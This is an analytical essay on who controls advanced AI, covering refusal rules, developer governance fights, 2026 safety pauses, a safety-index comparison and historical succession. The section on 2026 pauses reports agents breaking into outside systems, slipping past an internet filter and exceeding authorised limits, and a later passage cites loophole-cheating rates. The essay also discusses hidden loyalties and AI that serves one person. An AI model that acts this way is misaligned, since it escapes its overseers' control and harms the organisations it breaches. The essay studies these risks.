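Refusal rules restrain a leader only if he cannot rewrite them. Developers can revise their published rules, retrain their models, and build versions without the usual restrictions. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, covers its general-access models but not every specialised model it trains. A chief executive who can order retraining without anyone's consent can remove a refusal much more easily than Nixon could find a willing attorney general.

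The dispute between the US government and Anthropic in early 2026 raised the same problem from the customer's side, though it concerned terms of use rather than the model's training. Anthropic did not want the defence department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The disagreement led to Trump's order to drop the company's products and to the supply-chain designation that a court later halted.

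The government had a serious argument that Anthropic, unlike the president and Congress, was not elected, so it seems odd for a supplier to decide what the armed forces may do within the law. But "any lawful purpose" allows much more once AI is cheap. As Forethought notes, governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A law that was harmless when reading a million people's messages took thousands of officials may be dangerous when software can read them overnight.

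The court's order showed that a developer can refuse the government and get some protection from punishment. But a government that dislikes one company's terms can turn to another company, just as Nixon turned to Bork, so one developer's restrictions will have a limited effect unless its competitors adopt similar ones or its model is much better than theirs. The refusal did at least make the disagreement public, so legislators and voters could take sides.

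Legislation could be a more democratic way to decide which orders AI systems must refuse. Laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to repeal, and a law could require the systems of every developer that sells to the government to refuse the same orders. A president or chief executive would then need the legislature's consent to change the rules.

Somebody has to make sure that the models in use still follow the rules, whoever writes them. Forethought proposes that several people review all the code used in developing a model, and that separate teams control different stages of the work. Developers could also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store it in several safe places, so that anyone who checked the model against it could tell whether someone had altered the model. These measures make the leader depend on other people again, which restores a little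 of the restraint that automation removes. They also slow down the work, and the leader could use the delay to justify abolishing them.

### Sharing access

A leader has less of an advantage if other people can use AI as capable as his. Forethought recommends making most of the AI's strategic abilities public. If an ability is too dangerous to make public, it recommends sharing it with employees, directors, auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A director with access to the same system as the chief executive could ask it what the company's reports leave out. Stix and colleagues propose that companies grant access to an internal system according to what each person needs, and that a special board oversee how the company uses it.

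The coup report describes two ways to prevent one person from controlling too much force through military AI. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still have to persuade his subordinates. Alternatively, orders to a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto them. Both arrangements would deliberately restore the dependence on others that automation removed.

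If AI can help design weapons, each additional user makes theft or misuse more likely, so sharing access to guard against a president may help a terrorist. The coup report argues that it is far more dangerous for one person to have such a system than for several trusted bodies to have it, and that if nobody is supposed to have it, the safeguards must be strong enough to keep out the developer's own executives. But a government worried about spies will find it easier to restrict access than to extend it.

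Having several suppliers can also give false reassurance. An army might buy drones from five companies so that no single company could turn the whole force against the government. But if all five used the same developer's AI to design their drones, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to every company's drones. To avoid this, the companies would need to use AI from independent developers, and there may not be many of those.

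A single national AI project, which some American politicians have called for, would make shared access harder to arrange. No rival developer could check its systems, and without competition for customers, it would have less reason to release its best models. But it might also reduce the pressure to race and be better at keeping out foreign spies. Such a project could therefore reasonably appeal to someone worried mainly about accidents and theft, but not to someone worried mainly about the director's power.

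### Oversight by legislatures

Legislatures are the usual check on a powerful executive, and Forethought recommends giving them their own technical experts and regular information about what the leading developers can do. Several members from every major party should receive this information, it says, so that the leader's allies cannot keep it to themselves.

But a legislature needs to know what is happening. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence would require speed and secrecy, which would shut the public out. They also argue that a superintelligent system that gave a country an advantage over its enemies would give the people controlling it a similar advantage at home, and that this is probably incompatible with democratic checks and balances. If they are right, an elected government that entered the race to defend democracy might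 end democracy at home by winning.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people may not understand what is happening in time to cooperate against extreme concentration of power, even though almost nobody wants it. Powerful people could deliberately confuse them, or technology could change too quickly for them to follow. If a legislature spent a year investigating a model, the developer would have replaced it several times before the report came out.

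A legislature also needs someone to enforce its decisions. When Congress removes a president, he loses power because the armed forces and the civil service start obeying his successor. AI that had learned to obey whoever holds the office would do the same, but AI that had learned to obey one named person would go on obeying him after the vote, and might help him stay in power permanently. Legislators would therefore have to check, well before they had any reason to remove someone, whether developers had trained government AI to serve an office or a person.

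### Trust in one good leader

Some people think AI needs none of these restraints. In September 2026, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A fuller argument for this view might be that committees are too slow for a technology that changes every month, that courts and company boards answer to nobody, and that voters can at least choose a capable leader and replace him after four years.

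Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite view. It credits checks and balances for the United States' survival over 250 years, since not all its presidents have been "saints or geniuses". It likewise argues that an AI model's good personality cannot replace the democratic process. On this view, even a benevolent AI would be a dictator if it decided everything for people, so developers should train safeguards into models without putting the AI, or any single company or government, in charge.

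The disagreement is partly about evidence. The post credits checks that have always relied on people, including Richardson, Ruckelshaus and the judges who ruled against Nixon. Those checks have never had to restrain a president whose staff could not refuse orders, so the record supports keeping them but cannot show that they would still work after automation. It gives even less support to relying on the president's character. Voters re-elected Nixon by a huge margin in 1972 before they knew most of what his staff had done for him, and they found out later because some of those staff talked.

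Forethought argues that today's leaders have a reason to accept limits on themselves. Nobody yet knows who will control the most powerful AI, so each leader has an interest in rules that would restrain a rival who gained control first. Forethought also expects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. Both arguments are stronger now than they will be later, because a leader who is confident of winning has little to gain from accepting limits.

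## How the governing arrangements of AI developers have held up

Several leading AI developers started with rules meant to keep one person or company from controlling the most powerful AI. Investors, rivals, governments and ambitious executives have since put those rules under pressure. The developers' record under that pressure gives some idea of how well an institution keeps its promises once its technology is worth a great deal of money.

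### The emails about a dictator

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work, before anyone could monopolise it. A month earlier, Sam Altman had told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI's power. He was especially afraid of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

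OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection favours OpenAI. The collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds messages from the court case.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars for computers. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. Two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were willing to let him have control for two or three years, but they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. In September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four of the first seven directors. He expected it to grow to perhaps sixteen members, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence.

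A week later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that control, but his negotiating had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that let him become a dictator if he chose to, when they could create one that didn't. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left in February 2018, and the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

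Brockman and Sutskever judged the structure by what it would permit rather than by Musk's stated intentions. But they had nearly accepted it. They admitted in the same email that they had not objected earlier because they saw a prospect of making money within two or three years. They also credited Altman with standing up to Musk when they had not.

In 2017, Musk apparently told Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave OpenAI. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. In 2023, employees' threat to leave determined who ran OpenAI.

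### The board that dismissed Altman

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. The directors' duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave the public and the staff no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

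The board had the legal power to remove Altman and used it, so the rules worked as written. The board still lost, because OpenAI would have been worth very little to the mission or to anyone else if all its staff had moved to Microsoft. The directors had no financial stake in the company, but many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion, which also gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

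The staff can be defended as a check on a board that had made a drastic decision without explaining it. In March 2024, a law firm's review for the new board concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Doubts about his candour continued. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, lawyers asked Altman about testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that he told different people opposite things. He repeatedly said he had not seen the former employees' testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

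If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's work when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, his return would have depended less on the employees than on whether those systems took orders from him or from the board.

### What the restructuring kept

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares, without the limit on profits that the company had imposed in 2019. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would partly own but no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to object. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

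The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) valued its stake in the company at $130 billion at the time. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. Investors got rid of the profit limit, but the two attorneys general preserved more of the original arrangement than the nonprofit's own board had proposed to keep.

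Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court through a suit he had filed in 2024. He sought Altman's removal and damages of $150 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, though SFist puts the damages at between $79 billion and $134 billion. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reports that an antitrust part of the case was still unresolved.

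The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. It suggests that a founder or donor will struggle to enforce such promises once the organisation has changed, particularly one who owns a competitor. Engadget reports that the judge was reluctant to undo what the attorneys general had agreed, so the attorneys general were probably the last people with a realistic chance to demand more.

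### DeepMind's failed bid

When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. They then spent years asking for an independent legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

Google ended the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision that May and wrote that a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and Hassabis became head of the combined unit, which gave him responsibility for much more of Google's AI but no power to refuse Google's demands.

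DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its computers and salaries, and DeepMind could not easily have found that money elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had legal control of the business when investors asked for changes. A developer that wants an independent check on its owner probably has to create one before it is sold.

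Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses at first, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. These companies are controlled in very different ways, so government demand and competition seem to have mattered more than who held voting power.

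### Anthropic's trust and its pledge

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company from focusing only on profit. Its trustees have chosen several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. The board also has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard.

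There is no public record of the trust removing a director, or of its directors overruling Dario Amodei. Outsiders cannot tell whether he consults the directors and avoids proposals they would reject, whether they agree with him, or whether they are reluctant to confront him. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive.

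In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the earlier example of two companies skipping safety tests illustrates it. However, Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. A pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and if competitors' behaviour can cancel the pledge, outsiders can no longer use it to predict what the company will do.

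Under the existing policy, a revision needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. This requirement would have stopped Amodei from changing the promise alone on impulse, but it gave much less protection against a pressure that everyone involved in the decision felt.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and one of its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that these voluntary rules have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable. Neither Meta's pledge, which depended on one man, nor Anthropic's, which depended on a board, a trust and seven founders, survived intact.

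Commercial pressure on Anthropic has grown since. Mowshowitz reads its October 2026 filing as committing the company to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale. Together, these sums would cover less than a third of that spending, so most of the money will have to come from future revenue or further borrowing and investment. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares sold in November, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

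The trust has no financial interest in these decisions, but its directors will have to consider whether a long pause would leave the company unable to pay its bills. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. This warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain about a pause but doesn't make one more likely.

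### Who paused in 2026

Several developers stopped work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

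On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

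The interruption was fairly short. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called the latest frontier model. The new model may have fixed the problem, but OpenAI made that judgment itself and stood to earn money from the release.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It took these steps six months after dropping its promise to pause, so an institution may still stop when it has not promised to. But these halts were partial and temporary, whereas the old pledge was to pause the development of more capable models altogether.

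Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is some evidence that a founder with full control can stop a dangerous release without waiting for a committee. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful.

xAI's record is worse. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised and blamed a change to the instructions it gave the system. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence in 2026 of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked the results of xAI's danger tests to its decisions about releasing models. xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time. It released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 and had moved on to Grok 4.7 by December.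 Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should slow down, but does not seem to have announced a pause of his own.

These cases cannot show which kind of control leads to more caution. OpenAI and Anthropic may have paused more often because they had more accidents, or because they looked harder for them and told the public. A developer with few safety staff could have had similar accidents without noticing. None of the companies has shown that its board forced a pause on unwilling executives, so even the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic may reflect the judgement of a few managers.

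### Letters, accords and auditors

Some of the pressure to slow down came from a staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter can embarrass executives and make it easier for colleagues who share its concerns to speak up. But it is much weaker than the threat that brought Altman back in 2023, unless its signers are also prepared to stop work and the company still needs them.

Amodei took up the same theme on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since allowed some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic made clear in its share-sale filing that it would not slow down alone. The Future of Life Institute had found the same condition in earlier statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would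 all support a pause only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or explained who would decide when the pause should begin and end.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House office in charge had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

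A board committee is more independent at some companies than at others. Anthropic's founders cannot simply dismiss the trust's directors, but Musk can replace anyone on a committee at SpaceX, which owns xAI. An outside auditor could make more difference there, because an auditor who resigns or reports a serious problem attracts attention even when one person controls every vote. But if SpaceX chooses and pays the auditor and decides which findings to publish, Musk could look for a more agreeable one.

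The government has stronger tools than the accord. In June 2026, citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The order took effect faster than any known action by a developer's board. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills in Congress that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which they say would effectively write the administration's current approach into law.

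Such a regulator would apply the same rule to a company with one owner and a company with a complicated board. It would also give the government more power over AI, so the public would have to worry about who restrains the regulator and the president.

### Grades by type of control

Critics of individual control claim that founder-controlled developers are worse on safety. The latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, offers a rough test of that claim. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

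| Developer | Control | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and seven founders | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Company with two controlling founders | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | One founder | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Several founders and investors | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
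| Alibaba Cloud | Listed company | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | One founder | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | One founder | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Several founders and investors | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The claim looks strong across the six best-known developers but much weaker across all nine. Among the six, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, average 0.81. The other three, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, average 0.69, although no one person controls any of them. If control made no difference, three of the nine companies picked at random would average 0.81 or less about 15% of the time.

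Country explains part of this. The companies in the index operate under different laws and disclosure habits, and the index attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulatory environment. Comparing companies from the same country is fairer, and the individually controlled ones still rank lowest. Meta and xAI are the bottom two of the five American-owned developers, and DeepSeek is the lowest of the three Chinese ones. There are ten ways to pick two companies from five and three ways to pick one from three, so chance alone would produce this result one time in thirty.

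That calculation supports the critics, but less than it appears to. They had noticed the pattern before this edition came out, and the index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so the new grades largely repeat the evidence that suggested the claim. Comparing by country is also only one of several ways to divide the nine companies.

One indicator also measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so the index is partly based on the thing it would be used to test. But leaving out the whole governance area barely changes the ranking.

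The founders' worries about dangerous AI, rather than control, could also explain both the good grades and the unusual structures. The people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had these worries, and they hired safety researchers and tried to limit their own power or their owner's. DeepMind failed to get its independent structure and still ranks third, which suggests that the people and research it started with mattered more than the structure. Musk doesn't fit this explanation well. He warned about AI for years and helped found OpenAI for that reason, but the company he controls received an F.

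The index also measures what companies disclose better than it measures how safe they are. Its reviewers relied mainly on public documents and could not check most of the companies' claims. Evidence collection ended before the break-in at Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own breaches, so the grades do not reflect these incidents. The two developers with the highest grades had some of the year's most serious known accidents, though the accidents may be known only because those developers were open.

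Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Each company was under one man's control throughout, so the type of control cannot explain either change. Perhaps one person's priorities can quickly improve or damage a company's safety work, as the theory about the spread of outcomes would predict, but two companies over about six months are far too little evidence to establish that.

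Direct tests of AI models give more mixed results. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models cheat by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's model did worse than xAI's, but two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

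Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has led the board's safety committee, so it would be useful for another organisation to repeat the tests.

The index's advice to individual companies may be more useful than its ranking. It advises OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overriding their own safety advisers, and it says outsiders cannot tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Both developers are institutions, but a few executives at each may still be able to make the most dangerous decisions alone.

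## Succession: what happens when a holder dies, leaves or is replaced

Today's founders, directors and presidents will eventually give way to other people, who will hold their power over AI. A founder has to leave his shares to somebody, and boards lose members to retirement and death. Anyone who trusts a particular holder therefore also has to consider who will succeed that holder, and how.

### The crown prince problem

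Every personal dictatorship will someday face a succession crisis, as Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, and the prospect affects how the dictator rules long before he dies. Hereditary monarchies had the same problem. According to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), the death of a European monarch between 1000 and 1800 brought a period of insecurity, often with civil or foreign war, that lasted until a new monarch was firmly on the throne.

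A ruler can try to prevent a fight over succession by naming an heir. But the heir then has the means and the motive to overthrow the ruler, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown prince problem in 1952. The position brings allies and resources. Overthrowing the ruler would let the heir rule sooner and for longer, and would remove the risk that the ruler chooses someone else.

A ruler who names no successor faces a different danger, which political scientists call the coordination problem. His supporters know that a struggle will follow his death, and that the winner may imprison them rather than reward them. As he ages, they have less reason to stay loyal, and some may remove him early to settle the succession themselves.

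Suppose the ageing founder of an AI company is the only person who can command its best system. If he gives his deputy full access now, the deputy can lock him out. If he gives nobody access, several executives may try to take control of the system when he dies, and each will have a reason to act before the others.

The ruler must also decide how much power to give an heir. *Last step to the throne* explains that too little makes the handover harder, and too much tempts the heir to take over early. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) studied 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011, and argue that rulers name successors only when able to remove them. Heirs who behave aggressively are then less likely to reach office. This favours patient or weak heirs, who may not be best able to handle a dangerous technology.

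Some regimes kept the succession uncertain on purpose. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, describes how Mexican presidents chose their successors from the cabinet between 1934 and 2000. Each president appeared to be considering three or four ministers and told the party his choice as late as possible, so the losers had no time to organise. This produced 11 peaceful handovers. For two centuries the Ottoman Empire had no formal rule of succession. When a sultan died, his sons raced to the capital from the provinces they governed, and the one who won over the court and the army had the others killed. Uncertainty seems to have worked better in Mexico partly because presidents left after six years, so an ambitious minister had no need to kill the president or wait for him to die.

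### Eight centuries of European monarchs

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the oldest son inherits, could solve two problems of succession. Supporters know who will rule next, and a son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die, while a brother or general of the ruler's own age may not be.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counts a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. It compares primogeniture with two other common succession rules, election by the elite and agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's oldest brother comes before his sons.

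| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap to the successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

These differences could reflect the period or the country rather than the succession rule. After allowing for trends over time, Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of being deposed at any given point in their reigns than elected monarchs. The difference fell to 63% when they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

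Another possibility is that only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. Primogeniture was still associated with a 66% lower risk in comparisons of different periods within the same state, which remove the effect of permanent differences between states. But these comparisons cannot fully rule out that a state adopted primogeniture just as its crown was becoming stronger for other reasons.

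Agnatic seniority did worse than election, even though it made the next ruler clear. In comparisons within states, the risk of deposition was at least two and a half times as high. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that it is more dangerous for a ruler to have an heir of about his own age than to have no clear heir. They also found monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were at least four times as likely to lose the throne as those whose sons did. This evidence is weaker, because rebels who depose a king have a reason not to crown his son.

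Primogeniture made kings safer by removing any choice over who became king. Kokkonen and Sundell found that when a state adopted it, foreign enemies were at first more likely to depose its monarchs, perhaps because more of them were inexperienced or inept. Primogeniture became an advantage only after two or three hundred years. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that other succession rules tended to produce adult rulers who were readier for battle.

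In the long run, though, the stability seems to have greatly helped states survive and avoid conquest. Of the 11 states that used only election or seniority throughout the period, none survived, and foreign invaders conquered nine. Of the 19 that used only primogeniture, ten survived, and eight of the other nine joined other states peacefully.

A founder's family could similarly keep an AI company stable for generations. But when a medieval king was a child or a fool, ministers and nobles could still run the kingdom. If obedient AI takes orders from whoever inherits the company, a foolish heir will have as much power as the founder had. Nor can anyone wait two centuries to see whether family succession works.

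### Heirs in modern dictatorships

Political scientist Anne Meng found that dictators very rarely passed power to their children between 1946 and 2015, based on a global dataset (New Economic School, *Anne Meng presented her paper "Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession"*). Having a ruling party did not predict peaceful handovers well. Meng thinks constitutional rules matter more. She argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) that a good succession rule has to protect the current leader from coups while giving the successor enough power to take office peacefully.

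In *Countering Coups* (2017), Frantz and Stein found that dictators with established succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that such rules give some ambitious insiders more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so plotters struggle to find allies. The heir may also protect the ruler directly. In the mathematical model in *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, a named heir is a serious threat to the ruler but also makes it harder for other challengers to take power, because they would have to defeat both men.

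Sharman disputes whether succession rules make dictators secure or secure dictators adopt succession rules. He estimated the risk of a coup in 103 countries, using 2,400 yearly observations, and checked which autocracies had a vice president, the strongest kind of designated successor. Autocracies were less likely to have one when the risk was high. If secure dictators are more likely to name heirs, succession rules may appear to create security that the dictators already had.

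Frantz and Stein anticipated this problem. One of their tests used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a country has succession rules but don't influence coups in any other way. Such factors are hard to find, so the test reduces the doubt without removing it. Both sides could also be partly right, since a secure ruler who names an heir may become more secure. But naming an heir can also bring a ruler down. Sharman attributes the fall of Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's long-serving president, to his firmly establishing his wife as his successor, which left her rival with no route to power except a coup.

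A dictatorship usually survives the dictator's death. Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87% of cases, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. After other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars, the figure was 43%. This comparison makes deaths in office look more stabilizing than they are, because rebels and invaders often set out to destroy the regime as well as remove its leader. Sharman cites the same two researchers for a 25% chance that an autocracy collapses after its ruler dies, a figure that may cover a longer period.

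A dictator's death therefore does not reliably end a dictatorship. Large changes in economic growth after some autocrats died suggest that it can still affect what the regime does.

AI could make the crown prince problem easier for a ruler to manage. An heir who wants to stage a coup needs soldiers, and he could not recruit machines that obey only the ruler. The ruler could then name an heir decades in advance without fearing a coup. But when the ruler died, all his power would pass at once to whomever the system recognised as its next master. If his instructions were unclear, two claimants might each control part of an automated army, with no generals or ministers to push them towards a settlement.

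### How institutions drift

Institutions handle succession better because no single death leaves power without a holder. When a director dies, the remaining directors keep working and follow a rule for filling the seat. But new leaders may want different things from the founders. For example, if each generation of leaders has a 95% chance of keeping the founders' purpose, that purpose has about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers and a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

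The sociologist Robert Michels gave a reason to expect such change in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied socialist parties because they promised equality. If a small group came to control even these, he thought, the cause must lie in organisation itself. A large party needs full-time officials, who become experts in its business and control its money and newspapers. Most members have neither the time nor the knowledge to challenge them. The officials also depend on the party for their living, so they start to put its survival above its original aims. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

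His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which abandoned one of its oldest commitments three years later. In 1870 August Bebel and Wilhelm Liebknecht, two of the party's founders, had refused to vote for loans for the war against France. By 1914 the party had about a million members and had promised for years to resist a European war. On 3 August its members of parliament decided by 78 votes to 14 to support the government's war loans, and the next day they all voted in favour. Hugo Haase, a party chairman who had opposed the decision in private, read out the statement supporting it.

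Michels's theory explains part of this. The government had banned the party's organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the party's leaders feared that opposing the war would bring another ban. But many of them also believed that Russia had forced Germany to defend itself, and many ordinary members agreed. The leaders may have changed their minds about the war without caring any more about their jobs than Bebel did.

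Michels's iron law of oligarchy also has exceptions. The American typographers' union had two competing parties for much of the twentieth century, and its members regularly voted their leaders out. An institution can probably slow the drift towards oligarchy by letting an organised opposition develop inside it, though few AI companies would welcome one.

A faction can change an institution much faster than gradual drift can. On a board of nine that fills its own vacancies by majority vote, five allies can choose every new director. Once the other four have left, the allies control all nine seats without breaking a rule. If an outside body appoints some of the directors, the faction has to capture that body too. OpenAI's change of form had a different main cause, the need for investors' money.

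Leaders can also abolish the rules of succession. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent another one-man dictatorship by introducing fixed terms and a mandatory retirement age. The presidential term limit dated only from 1982, and China abolished it under Xi Jinping.

Institutions sometimes improve by drifting from their founders' purposes. The original US Constitution protected slavery, and later generations used its amendment procedure to abolish it.

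### Rulers who do not die

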